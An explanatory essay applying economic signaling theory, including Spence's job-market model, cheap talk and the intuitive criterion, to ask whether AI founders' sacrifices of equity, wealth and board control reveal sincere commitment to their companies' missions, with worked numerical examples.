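# Costly signaling theory and AI founders' sacrifices of equity, wealth and control

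## Signals, cheap talk and what AI founders gave up

Signaling theory is the branch of economics that studies how actions reveal hidden traits. One person knows something about herself that another person needs to know, such as how able she is or how safely she drives. Saying that she is able or drives safely isn't enough, because people who aren't or don't would say the same. But she can sometimes show it by doing something that those people would not find worth doing. Economists have developed the theory since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants, insurance customers and manufacturers in mind.

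The same difficulty arises with the founders of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both profess a mission beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Vanity Fair that the mission ranks ahead of the share price and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, 2026).

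Economists call the person who hears such a statement the receiver. Here the receiver may be an engineer choosing an employer, an investor, a regulator or an ordinary citizen, and has to judge the statement without seeing the founder's motive. A sincere founder would put the stated mission ahead of personal gain when the two conflict. A strategic founder wants money, power or status and professes the mission because it helps to get them. The two will behave alike for long stretches, since a company has to raise money and sell products whatever its founder's motive. They behave differently only when mission and gain conflict, and by then the receiver has usually given the founder work, money or leeway.

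People can demonstrate some traits directly. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the example of a pianist, who can show her skill by playing. Founders can't demonstrate their motives that way, so they can only convey them through words and acts.

### When words are enough

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker nothing and binds no one. Cheap talk can still have large effects, because people act on what they hear. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that this is why it can be honest, since a misinformed listener makes mistakes that sometimes hurt the speaker too.

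Their example is a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire a worker, Sally, for one of two jobs. One job needs high ability, and the other suits someone of low ability because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her own ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. The table shows what each gains, with Sally's figure first.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
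| Sally has high ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally has low ability | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally will tell the truth here, and Rayco can believe her, because lying would get her a job she does not want. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it rather than 0, with the other payoffs unchanged. Every Sally now claims high ability, so the claim carries no information and Rayco still sees even odds that she has it. The demanding job is worth 0.5 to the firm on average (half a chance of 1) and the undemanding job 1.5 (half a chance of 3), so Rayco puts Sally in the undemanding job whatever she says. A high-ability Sally gets 0, although she told the truth.

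Sobel states the general rule that if every type of speaker wants the same response from the listener, then in equilibrium the listener responds the same way to every message. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone. The rule holds because if two messages drew different responses, every speaker would send the one that drew the better response.

A founder's claim to put the mission first is close to cheap talk. Trust brings recruits, capital and patience from regulators, and a strategic founder wants those at least as much as a sincere one does. The claim may well be true, but the receiver would hear it even if it were false.

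Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much talk can convey when two parties' interests partly agree, as they do in most relationships. Suppose an adviser knows the right budget for a public project, a figure between 0 and 100, and always wants 10 more than that to be spent. The official who sets the budget thinks every figure equally likely. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the distance between the budget and the figure they prefer. The official cannot rely on an exact figure from the adviser. If she took it at face value, the adviser would add 10; if she subtracted 10 to correct for this, the adviser would add 20, and so on.

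A vague statement fares better. Suppose the adviser says only "small" or "large", and the official takes "small" to mean below 30 and "large" to mean above it. She then spends 15 or 65, the middle of each range. An adviser who knows that the right figure is exactly 30 wants 40, which lies 25 away from either budget, so he does not care which word he uses. With a lower figure in mind he prefers the budget of 15, and with a higher one the budget of 65. He has no reason to lie, and the official learns something. If the adviser's bias were 5, he could credibly use three grades. With a bias of 25 or more his words would convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved the general version: the more alike the two sides' preferences, the more informative their talk can be. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in one of the original proofs and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

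Some of what founders say falls in this middle ground. A founder who sincerely tells applicants that the company will spend heavily on safety research wants to hire people who like that kind of work, whereas an insincere founder who said the same would end up with disappointed staff. How much this deters a strategic founder from making a false promise depends on how soon the staff find out and how easily they can leave.

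Farrell and Rabin also note that people lie less than game theory predicts, and question one another less. So some founders will tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, but those who do lie will get away with it more easily.

### Spence's job market

An act may be credible when talk is not. Most of the later theory builds on the model in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be. Suppose half of the applicants are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2. Applicants can acquire schooling, which in this model teaches them nothing useful. Counting time and effort as well as money, each unit of schooling costs the less able 1 and the more able half that. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly.

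Applicants' choices then depend on the amount of schooling. Without schooling they earn 1. The table shows how much of a wage of 2 they keep after subtracting the cost of schooling.

| Schooling the employer looks for | Less able applicant keeps | More able applicant keeps | Who acquires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 units | 1.2 | 1.6 | everyone |
| 1.5 units | 0.5 | 1.25 | only the more able |
| 2.4 units | −0.4 | 0.8 | no one |

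If the employer requires 0.8 units of schooling, it pays everyone 2 and discovers that half of them are worth only 1. A requirement of 2.4 units leads it to pay everyone 1, and it discovers that half are worth 2. Of these three requirements, only 1.5 units produces results that match the employer's belief, though any requirement between 1 and 2 would also work. Above 1, the schooling costs less able workers more than the extra wage they would earn. Below 2, more able workers still gain from it because they pay half as much.

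Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two kinds of people act differently and so reveal which kind they are. Spence points out that if schooling cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing however much they spent. Even a difference in cost is not always enough. If schooling came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would be too little to set the able apart, and three would cost them more than they would gain from the higher wage.

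In a pooling equilibrium both kinds of people act alike, so the act reveals nothing. Spence's model has these equilibria too, though he does not use the name. Suppose the employer draws no conclusion from a lack of schooling and pays everyone without it the average, 1.5. Schooling would raise an applicant's wage to 2, a gain of only 0.5. If the employer requires 1.5 units of schooling for that wage, even the more able would have to spend 0.75 to get it. Nobody does, so the employer never meets an applicant who might contradict its expectations. Those expectations are the only difference from the separating case, since the costs and the requirement are the same. Everyone is also better off with 1.5, because under separation the less able had 1 and the more able had 1.25 after the cost of schooling.

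Pooling can also happen when everyone gets the same schooling. If the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of schooling and 1 to anyone without, both kinds of applicant acquire the 0.4 units, since after the cost of schooling the less able keep 1.1 and the more able 1.3. The requirement can last indefinitely, although it doesn't help the employer distinguish between them. If people came to expect the same sacrifice of every founder in an industry, it could also persist without distinguishing one founder from another.

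Because several stable outcomes are possible, game theorists have looked for ways to rule some out. One test that Sobel describes, the intuitive criterion, depends on who could gain from an unexpected act. In the case where nobody attends school and everyone earns 1.5, one applicant might turn up with 0.8 units of schooling. A less able applicant could keep at most 1.2 by doing this, which is worse than 1.5, while a more able one could keep 1.6. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is able and pay 2. Once applicants see that, the outcome in which nobody attends school is no longer stable.

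That argument applies even if only one applicant in a thousand is less able, which is awkward. The able would then end up with about 1.5 after the cost of enough schooling to set themselves apart, compared with an average wage of 1.999 if nobody got the schooling. Sobel allows that pooling may be the more plausible outcome when the less able are that rare.

For founders, sacrifice replaces schooling as the signal, and sincerity replaces ability as the trait being signaled. A receiver can learn something from the sacrifice only if a strategic founder would lose more by making it than being trusted is worth, while a sincere founder would lose no more than that.

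### Revealing a motive and binding a founder

Schooling reveals something about an applicant but leaves her free to do as she likes afterwards, whereas a commitment limits what a founder can do later, whatever she then wants. Turning down a fortune may show what a founder cares about today, but it won't stop her from acting differently if she cares about something else in five years. If she has legally handed over the power to dismiss directors, she can no longer dismiss them, even if she signed the papers cynically. A receiver who relies on such an arrangement needs to know who can amend it, and can worry less about the founder's character.

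A promise alone rarely binds the person who makes it. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two partners who each choose high or low effort. If both work hard, each gains 7, and if both slack, each gains 6. If only one works hard, the slacker gains 8 and the other 5. Saying "I will work hard" is worthless here, because the speaker does better by slacking whatever the partner believes or does. By contrast, if one of two friends says which restaurant she is going to and the other believes her, she has a reason to go there, because her friend will be there. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. A strategic founder's promise to put the mission first is not self-committing, because the trust it wins gives that founder no reason to keep it.

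Writers on AI policy sometimes use "costly signal" for both functions. A brief on AI from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines costly signals as statements or actions whose sender loses something by backing down. One mechanism in the brief is sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start. These are close to Spence's schooling, because the money is gone whatever the sender does next, so spending it can inform observers but can't restrain the sender. Another is tying hands, by which CSET means making public commitments. This is closer to commitment in the sense used here, but a founder who has only made a public statement can still retreat from it and accept the embarrassment.

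Giving voting power to someone else constrains any founder who does it. It may also signal that the founder craves power less than others do, because a founder who craves power will mind the loss more.

### What the founders gave up

Altman turned down an equity stake in OpenAI when the company was setting up its ownership structure, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity in the company to philanthropic causes, as Sataua reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). A separate body holds power over each company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of OpenAI when the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI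 IPO Date*.

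## When a founder's sacrifice separates the sincere from the strategic

A small model, based on the logic of Spence's job-market model, shows how large a founder's sacrifice must be to reveal a motive. Suppose a founder gives up an amount s of personal wealth. If this convinces receivers that the founder is sincere, the added trust is worth T to the founder. A sincere founder puts weight a on each dollar of their own wealth, and a strategic founder puts weight b on it, so the sacrifice costs the sincere founder a × s and the strategic founder b × s.

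Now suppose receivers trust everyone who gives up s and nobody who doesn't. The sacrifice separates the two kinds of founder if it costs the strategic one more than T and the sincere one no more than T:

b × s > T and a × s ≤ T

Solving for s, the sacrifice must be more than T/b and at most T/a. No such sacrifice exists unless b is greater than a.

Suppose T = $5 billion, a = 0.2 and b = 1. These figures, like all the founder figures that follow, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real founder. A weight of 0.2 means that losing a dollar hurts the sincere founder as much as losing 20 cents hurts the strategic one. To separate the two founders, the sacrifice must be more than $5 billion and at most $25 billion. At $10 billion, the strategic founder would end up $5 billion behind, while the sincere founder would bear the equivalent of a $2 billion loss and still come out ahead.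 At $40 billion, even the sincere founder would end up behind, so neither founder makes the sacrifice.

Sincere and strategic founders would both give up $2 billion if the strategic founder stood to gain $5 billion by doing so. A receiver therefore can't judge from the dollar amount alone whether a sacrifice was big enough to distinguish them.

### How the range narrows or closes

A strategic founder may recover some of the money by other routes, perhaps through investments in firms that do business with the company. If 60% comes back, each dollar given up costs that founder only 40 cents, so the sacrifice must exceed $12.5 billion ($5 billion divided by 0.4). Sacrifices between $12.5 billion and $25 billion still separate the sincere founder from the strategic one, but that range disappears once 80% comes back.

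Returns do the most harm when receivers don't know about them. Receivers would take a $10 billion sacrifice as proof of sincerity, and a strategic founder would make it because it would cost only $4 billion after returns and earn trust worth $5 billion. If money came back to the sincere founder at the same rate, the upper limit would also rise, to $62.5 billion. Receivers who knew about the returns could restore separation by expecting a larger sacrifice.

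With a pledge, the founder may never pay. If a strategic founder would honour a pledge with probability 0.1, it costs that founder a tenth of its size on average, so it must exceed $50 billion to be a deterrent. A sincere founder, who is certain to honour it, will pledge at most $25 billion, so no pledge separates the two. A pledge could separate them only if the strategic founder's chance of honouring it were above 0.2, the ratio of a to b.

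Trust may also be worth more to one founder than to the other. Suppose it is worth $30 billion to the strategic founder and $5 billion to the sincere one. The sacrifice must exceed $30 billion to deter the strategic founder, but the sincere founder would give up at most $25 billion, so separation fails again. Separation is still possible when both founders value trust highly. If it is worth $30 billion to each, any sacrifice above $30 billion and up to $150 billion would work.

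A founder who plans to drop the mission when that becomes profitable may gain more from being trusted than a sincere founder does, because trust can put them in a position to drop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models a similar problem between states. The United States is about to gain a decisive lead in AI and wants to assure a rival that it won't use that lead to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival isn't reassured, it starts a war in which each side loses, say, 10. A restrained United States gains 10 by being believed, because it avoids the war. An aggressive one also gets to dominate, which might be worth another 40. The aggressive state would therefore give up as much as 50 to be believed, and the restrained state only 10. Any upfront sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one.

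Patell and Guest conclude that money spent upfront carries no information in that setting. But their two kinds of state mind the expense equally, and founders may not. If trust were worth $10 billion to a sincere founder and $50 billion to a strategic one, some sacrifice would still separate them as long as the strategic founder minded losing a dollar more than five times as much as the sincere one did. Inferring sincerity from a founder's sacrifice assumes something like this, that founders differ by a larger factor in how much they mind losing money than in how much they value trust.

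That assumption is least likely to hold for a strategic founder who wants power or fame and has little use for more money. Suppose this founder's b is 0.1 and the sincere founder's is 0.2. The strategic founder would then give up as much as $50 billion to win trust, and the sincere founder at most $25 billion. Only the strategic founder would give up $40 billion, so a receiver who took that sacrifice as a sign of sincerity would always be wrong. Giving up votes is a better test of such a founder than giving up money.

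| Change to the starting case | Sacrifice must exceed | Sacrifice can be at most | Can any sacrifice separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5bn | $25bn | yes |
| 60% of the strategic founder's loss comes back | $12.5bn | $25bn | yes |
| Strategic founder honours a pledge with probability 0.1 | $50bn | $25bn | no |
| Trust is worth $30bn to the strategic founder | $30bn | $25bn | no |
| Strategic founder's weight on money is 0.1 | $50bn | $25bn | no |

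A combination of changes can eliminate the range of sacrifices that separates sincere founders from strategic ones, even when each change alone would not. If trust is worth $10 billion to the strategic founder, the range still runs from $10 billion to $25 billion. If that founder also recovers 60% of the loss, the lower limit rises to $25 billion and no sacrifice separates the two.

### When some of each kind make the sacrifice

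The model so far has one sincere founder and one strategic founder, but real founders of each kind will differ. Suppose the sacrifice is $10 billion, and 60% of strategic founders make it because they expect to gain more than that from being trusted. To a sincere founder, the loss is equivalent to only $2 billion, and 90% of sincere founders make the sacrifice because they think trust is worth at least that.

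A receiver who initially thinks sincere and strategic founders are equally common can picture 100 of each. If 90 of the sincere founders and 60 of the strategic ones make the sacrifice, then 90 of the 150 who make it are sincere. Seeing a founder make the sacrifice therefore raises the receiver's estimate that the founder is sincere from 50% to 60%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

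The receiver learns more when a founder doesn't make the sacrifice. Ten sincere and 40 strategic founders hold back, so only 20% of those who hold back are sincere. This applies only to founders who had the chance to make the sacrifice, which excludes those who never had a large stake to give up.

If 90% of sincere founders and 60% of strategic ones make a sacrifice, seeing it multiplies the odds that a founder is sincere by 1.5, whatever the receiver believed before. A receiver who started at 20% would move to about 27%, one at 50% to 60%, and one at 90% to about 93%. The share of strategic founders who make the sacrifice matters far more here than the share of sincere ones. If every sincere founder made it, the receiver who started at 50% would reach only 62.5%. If only 5% of strategic founders made it, the same receiver would reach about 95%.

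Several sacrifices by one founder can be stronger evidence of sincerity than one. Two that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would raise the receiver's belief that the founder is sincere from 50% to 69%, but only if they are independent, meaning that a strategic founder who made one would be no more likely than other strategic founders to make the second. That is doubtful, because a strategic founder who needs trust badly enough to give up shares probably also needs it badly enough to sign a pledge.

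Whether 60% is enough depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two similar jobs might reasonably act on it, but a legislator deciding whether to exempt a company from outside inspection would want a much higher figure.

### The cost to an impostor

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that an animal's signal doesn't have to be wasteful to be honest. In its simplest example, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one without harm, but dies if it claims more. Every animal then advertises its true quality and comes to no harm, because the penalty for exaggerating keeps it honest. For years before that, biologists had followed Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which says that a display such as the peacock's tail is honest because it is wasteful. People tend to take a similar view of sacrifices, judging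 them by how much they hurt the person who made them.

Lachmann and colleagues' result does not depend on a penalty as drastic as death. They prove that honest signaling can also cost almost nothing under a smooth cost function, as long as the cost rises steeply for signals just past the truth. Honest signals can still be costly, though. When a nestling begs for food, the noise may attract predators whether the chick is hungry or full. Where honest and dishonest signalers face the same cost, the models predict that honest signalers will have to bear it.

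In the founder model, the extreme case is a sincere founder with no interest in money, so that a is zero. She loses nothing she values by making the sacrifice, so there's no upper limit on what she would give up. Any sacrifice for which b × s is more than T separates her perfectly from strategic founders. The signal therefore works best when the sincere founder doesn't care about money and strategic founders do. The objection that a founder gave up nothing that mattered to her has force only if the strategic founder the receiver is worried about wouldn't have cared about the money either.

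Lachmann and colleagues also predict that signals don't need a built-in cost when the two sides' interests coincide or the receiver can check the claim. Male sparrows, for example, have a black bib whose size reflects how well they fight. The bib takes almost nothing to grow, but other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. A peahen can't test a peacock's genes before she mates, so the cost has to lie in the tail itself.

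Some of what founders say can be checked. A public company must disclose how many shares its executives own, and it risks legal penalties for misstating the figure. A founder's statement in such a filing that she holds no shares is therefore credible, even though making it requires no sacrifice. But a receiver can't inspect the motive behind her holding before deciding, much as a peahen can't inspect a peacock's genes.

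Built-in costs also have a weakness. Signalers have a strong incentive to find a less costly way of producing the same impression, and Lachmann and colleagues point out that such discoveries could eventually make a signal useless. When receivers impose the cost by punishing cheats, the cheats can't reduce it themselves, but receivers must read the signal correctly. If sparrows often misjudged one another's bibs, honest birds would have to fight too.

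### Which sacrifice receivers come to expect

Even with the costs fixed, the model allows more than one outcome. In the starting case, receivers could expect sincere founders to give up any amount above $5 billion and up to $25 billion, and the founders' choices would confirm that expectation. If receivers trust only founders who give up $20 billion, sincere founders do so, because they bear the equivalent of $4 billion for trust worth $5 billion. Strategic founders don't, so the receivers' belief is correct. The same would happen with $8 billion. Receivers could also expect no sacrifice and trust every founder halfway, which might be worth $2.5 billion to each. If they then read nothing into an unusual sacrifice, no founder has a reason to make one.

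An act's meaning depends partly on convention. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies this idea to AI companies, interpreting a signal by how a community uses it.

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed the intuitive criterion, under which an observer interprets an unexpected act by considering who could possibly gain from it. In their best-known example, a bully wants to fight weak strangers but not strong ones, and sees only what each stranger has for breakfast. Strong strangers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche, but all of them care more about avoiding a fight. Most strangers are strong, so the bully leaves people alone if everyone has the same breakfast. Everyone might have quiche if the bully believes that anyone drinking beer must be weak.

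Cho and Kreps reject that belief. A weak stranger who eats quiche without a fight already has his best possible result, so he couldn't gain by switching to beer, but a strong stranger could. The bully should therefore take beer as a sign of strength, and once he does, strong strangers order it. The outcome in which everyone drinks beer passes their test, although weak strangers drink it only to avoid a fight and the bully learns nothing from what anyone orders.

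The criterion favours the smallest sacrifice that separates sincere founders from strategic ones. Suppose receivers expect a sincere founder to give up $20 billion, and one founder gives up $8 billion. A strategic founder would lose by doing this even if it won complete trust, which is worth only $5 billion to such a founder. A sincere founder would gain, because giving up $8 billion costs her the equivalent of $1.6 billion, compared with $4 billion for giving up $20 billion. Receivers should therefore conclude that this founder is sincere. The same reasoning undermines any expectation well above $5 billion, so in the model giving up $20 billion is no better evidence of sincerity than giving up $6 billion. In practice, receivers don't know exactly what trust is worth to a strategic founder, so a larger sacrifice is stronger evidence of sincerity.

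As with schooling, the criterion also undermines the outcome in which nobody sacrifices and everyone gets half the trust. A strategic founder who gave up $3 billion could end up with at most $2 billion, less than the $2.5 billion from giving up nothing, while a sincere founder could end up with $4.4 billion.

The criterion can't repair a signal that costs sincere founders more than strategic ones. If a strategic founder would honour a pledge only one time in ten, a $10 billion pledge costs that founder $1 billion on average and a sincere founder the equivalent of $2 billion. Both could gain from making it, so the criterion gives receivers no reason to treat the pledge as a sign of sincerity. The criterion also doesn't help when founders have nothing more to give. Suppose every founder's whole stake is worth $2 billion and receivers have come to expect all of them to give it up, in return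 for half the trust. Strategic founders come out $0.5 billion ahead, and sincere founders can't stand out by giving up more.

### When the founder pays

Political scientists have studied a related problem, how governments convince one another that they mean what they say. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) introduced the distinction between sinking costs and tying hands. Leaders sink costs when they mobilize troops, for instance, and tie their hands by creating audience costs, penalties the public at home will impose if they back down. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between signaling and commitment, which scholars of international relations had often confused.

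In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Founders can't take much comfort from the absence of bluffing, because Fearon's leaders are trying to convince others that they will fight, while founders are trying to convince others that they won't abuse their position. That is closer to the problem Patell and Guest describe, where the untrustworthy side has the most to gain from being believed.

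Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two methods differ both in whether the sender bears the cost now or later and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterward. Combining these differences gives four possibilities, shown here with examples for a founder.

| | Founder bears the cost whatever happens | Cost depends on what the founder does |
|---|---|---|
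| Paid at the start | Sunk cost: refusing shares for good | Reducible cost: putting shares in escrow and getting them back if the promise holds |
| Paid later | Installment cost: irrevocable gifts due every year | Tied hands: a public promise that brings disgrace if broken |

In December 2017, Quek had 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory and sent a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. For sunk costs, installments and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible but a cost of 2 did not. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. Respondents may be right to ignore small sacrifices, but the experiment measured what they believed, not whether they were correct. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players randomly given a strong motive to fight were more likely to sink costs, but opponents were no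 more likely to give way when a player sank costs, so receivers can miss a signal that carries information.

CSET applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Investing in models whose workings people can interpret, for example, is a reducible cost. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a system card, a document describing the model's risks. The CSET researchers thought this did little to show a commitment to safety, because excitement over ChatGPT had overshadowed it. They thought better of Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable, and they classed the revenue it lost as an installment cost. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes this as praise for a competitor. Helen Toner, a co-author of the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. According to Fortune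 (2024), she said that Altman was furious about the brief and lied to other directors to try to push her out. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

A company indifferent to safety would also have lost revenue by delaying Claude. The founder model therefore suggests that the delay shows sincerity only if such a company would have minded the loss more, or gained less from a reputation for caution. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may count costs differently from governments and that not all signals are intentional. A founder may have given something up for legal or tax reasons, without meaning to send a message.

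Forgone equity is mainly a sunk cost, equal to what the shares were worth to the founder on the day of refusal. If they had a 5% chance of being worth $100 billion and were otherwise worthless, the founder gave up $5 billion on average, which in the starting case is just too little to separate sincere founders from strategic ones. A later rise in the share price makes the refusal more impressive but no more informative. Unlike a pure sunk cost, refusing shares also leaves the founder with less to gain from putting the share price ahead of the mission, so the signal works partly through later incentives. Quek notes that most real signals mix mechanisms in this way.

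Patell and Guest use the term "type shift problem" for the risk that a sender's aims change or that somebody else takes over. Suppose a receiver would lose 10 if she trusted a founder who then betrayed the mission, and 1 if she kept her distance from the start. Even if the sacrifice proved that the founder was sincere at the time, trust would make sense only if the chance of a later change were at most one in ten.

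An irrevocable donation pledge is an installment cost, because a strategic founder can't escape it. Quek points out that installments the sender can stop paying create their own commitment problem, and the sender may need some other reason to keep paying. If a pledge isn't legally binding, that reason is the embarrassment of breaking it, so the pledge works mostly by tying hands. Suppose a strategic founder pledges $20 billion and has a one in ten chance of honouring the pledge. The expected payment is $2 billion. For the total expected cost to exceed the $5 billion that trust is worth, the embarrassment of breaking the pledge would have to hurt as much as losing about $3.3 billion. A founder who doesn't mind bad press would feel far less than that.

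Of the founders' sacrifices, giving up control comes closest to literally tying their hands. Patell and Guest distinguish signals that make breaking a promise costly from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make breaking it impossible or nearly so. A board that founders can't dismiss is meant to be a foreclosure guarantee, while a board whose powers they can take back at best makes breaking the promise costly. In Patell and Guest's tied-hands model, when breaking the promise costs at least as much as it brings in, sincere and strategic senders both make the promise and keep it. The receiver learns nothing about which kind of sender she faces, but she is safe anyway. A sender's later change of heart also matters little, provided the gains from betrayal don't outgrow the penalty.

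Founders also differ in how much they lose by ceding control. The board will rarely obstruct a founder who never wants to depart from the mission, while one who plans to depart from it expects to lose something valuable. This is the pattern Lachmann and colleagues describe, in which honest signalers lose little and dishonest ones lose a lot. It holds only if the board can recognize a departure and is willing to act. A sincere founder may still lose something if the board misjudges what the mission requires.

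Ceding control can make another sacrifice informative. Suppose that, for the strategic founder who values trust at $30 billion, $25 billion of that comes from the chance to abandon the mission later. If that founder expects the board to block nine attempts in ten, the chance is worth only $2.5 billion, and trust as a whole is worth $7.5 billion. Any sacrifice above $7.5 billion and up to $25 billion would then separate the two founders, whereas no sacrifice of wealth could before. A founder who expects the board to give way will still value trust at close to $30 billion, so a $10 billion sacrifice will still be worth making.

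## The case that founders' sacrifices show sincere intent

Long before there were AI companies, lawyers and economists asked why anyone would start a business as a nonprofit, since its founders can never take the profits for themselves. Their answers give the best theoretical support for trusting founders who make sacrifices.

### An owner who cannot take the profit

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives the best-known explanation of why nonprofits exist, which he called contract failure. Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) still describes it as the leading economic theory of the subject. Buyers sometimes can't tell whether they got what they paid for, even afterwards. For example, someone who pays the relief charity CARE to feed a family overseas never sees the food arrive. If the charity had owners who could keep whatever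 was left over, they would profit from every meal it didn't deliver. A nonprofit may not distribute its profits to the people who control it, so they gain less from cheating, and a donor who knows this has more reason to give.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modeled the idea in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder decides whether the firm will be a nonprofit, sells a product, and chooses its quality after being paid. Courts can't judge the quality, so a contract doesn't help. Buyers foresee what the founder will do and pay accordingly. Poor quality also harms the founder's reputation or, if she cares about customers, gives her a bad conscience. The founder of a nonprofit can enjoy the surplus only through perks such as better offices and longer holidays, which are worth less to her than cash.

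Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 2, and producing quality q costs q²/2 dollars, so each improvement costs more than the last. For each unit short of 2, the founder suffers a loss of reputation or conscience that she values at $1. A founder who keeps the profit improves the product until further quality costs $1 per unit, which happens at q = 1. A founder who can't keep the profit can take it only as perks, and a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to her. She therefore gives up only 50 cents for each dollar she spends on quality, and improves the product until further quality costs $2 per unit, at q = 2. Buyers will pay $10 for quality 2 and $6 less for each unit short of it, so they will pay $4 for the first founder's product and $10 for the second's.

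| | Founder can keep the profit | Founder can only take perks |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 2 |
| Price buyers pay | 4 | 10 |
| Profit after production costs | 3.5 | 8 |
| What that profit is worth to the founder | 3.5 | 4 |
| Loss of reputation or conscience | 1 | 0 |
| Founder ends up with | 2.5 | 4 |

The founder is the same person in both columns and need not be altruistic in either. She chooses the nonprofit because buyers trust it enough to pay more. She would do better as an ordinary owner if buyers cared less about quality or if the business were more lucrative. If buyers paid only 3 less for each unit of quality short, she would end up with 5.5 by keeping the profit. If they would pay 20 for top quality, she would end up with 12.5 as an ordinary owner and 9 with the nonprofit's perks. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

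### Safety work that outsiders cannot see

Glaeser and Shleifer cite nursing homes as an example of hidden quality. For-profit homes evidently used more sedatives than nonprofit ones, because sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm, and relatives who visit once a week may not notice.

Safety work at an AI company is similarly hard to see. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but not how long the company spent looking for dangerous abilities before release, or whether managers overruled a researcher who wanted more time, at least not easily. Glaeser and Shleifer expect their result to hold wherever cutting quality hurts someone else, brings in money and has a non-financial downside for the founder. Skipping safety tests fits that description. If skipping a month of tests added $1 billion to a company's value, a founder with 10% of the shares would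 gain $100 million, while a founder with no shares would gain nothing from the higher price.

The comparison is weaker on who rewards trust. Buyers in the model pay more for quality because they suffer when it is poor, whereas an AI company's customers bear only a small part of the risk that a dangerous AI system poses to everyone. The reward for being trusted on safety therefore has to come mainly from staff, regulators and donors. This makes a founder's sacrifice harder to explain as good business, which helps the case for sincerity, because founders who get less in return have fewer selfish reasons to make the sacrifice.

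Outside inspection can also replace trust in the owner. The economist Sherwin Rosen asked Glaeser and Shleifer why diamond sellers don't form nonprofits. They replied that the Gemological Institute of America can certify a diamond's quality, and that the institute is a nonprofit, presumably to make it harder for sellers to corrupt. If outside testers could grade an AI company's safety work as reliably, receivers would have less need to know what its founders gave up.

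Glaeser and Shleifer add that, besides affecting incentives, nonprofit status may signal how much a founder cares about quality when buyers can't see this for themselves. They don't work out that model, but they note that it would meet the basic requirement of signaling, that the act be a relatively smaller sacrifice for those who have the trait. A founder who cares about quality would have spent more of the revenue on it anyway, so she has less profit to lose. Ghatak and Mueller (2010) note in *Thanks for nothing?* that Hansmann had also suggested that the nonprofit form could screen managers by how much they care about money.

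*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, directly attacks this reasoning. It argues that poor quality saves effort as well as money, and that a ban on taking profits doesn't stop a manager from enjoying the leisure. It also argues that the nonprofit form fails as a signal, because an untrustworthy provider who runs the business badly would have made little profit anyway and so gives up less than a trustworthy one. Both points apply to founders. A founder without shares can still enjoy the fame of being first to release a powerful model, and someone who expected an AI company to fail gave up little by refusing shares in it, whatever the motive.

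### Staff who share the mission

A founder's sacrifice may also affect who comes to work for the company. In Besley and Ghatak's model, from *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), some workers care whether a project succeeds, apart from what they earn from it, as long as they share the employer's mission. Employers and workers therefore do best when they share a mission.

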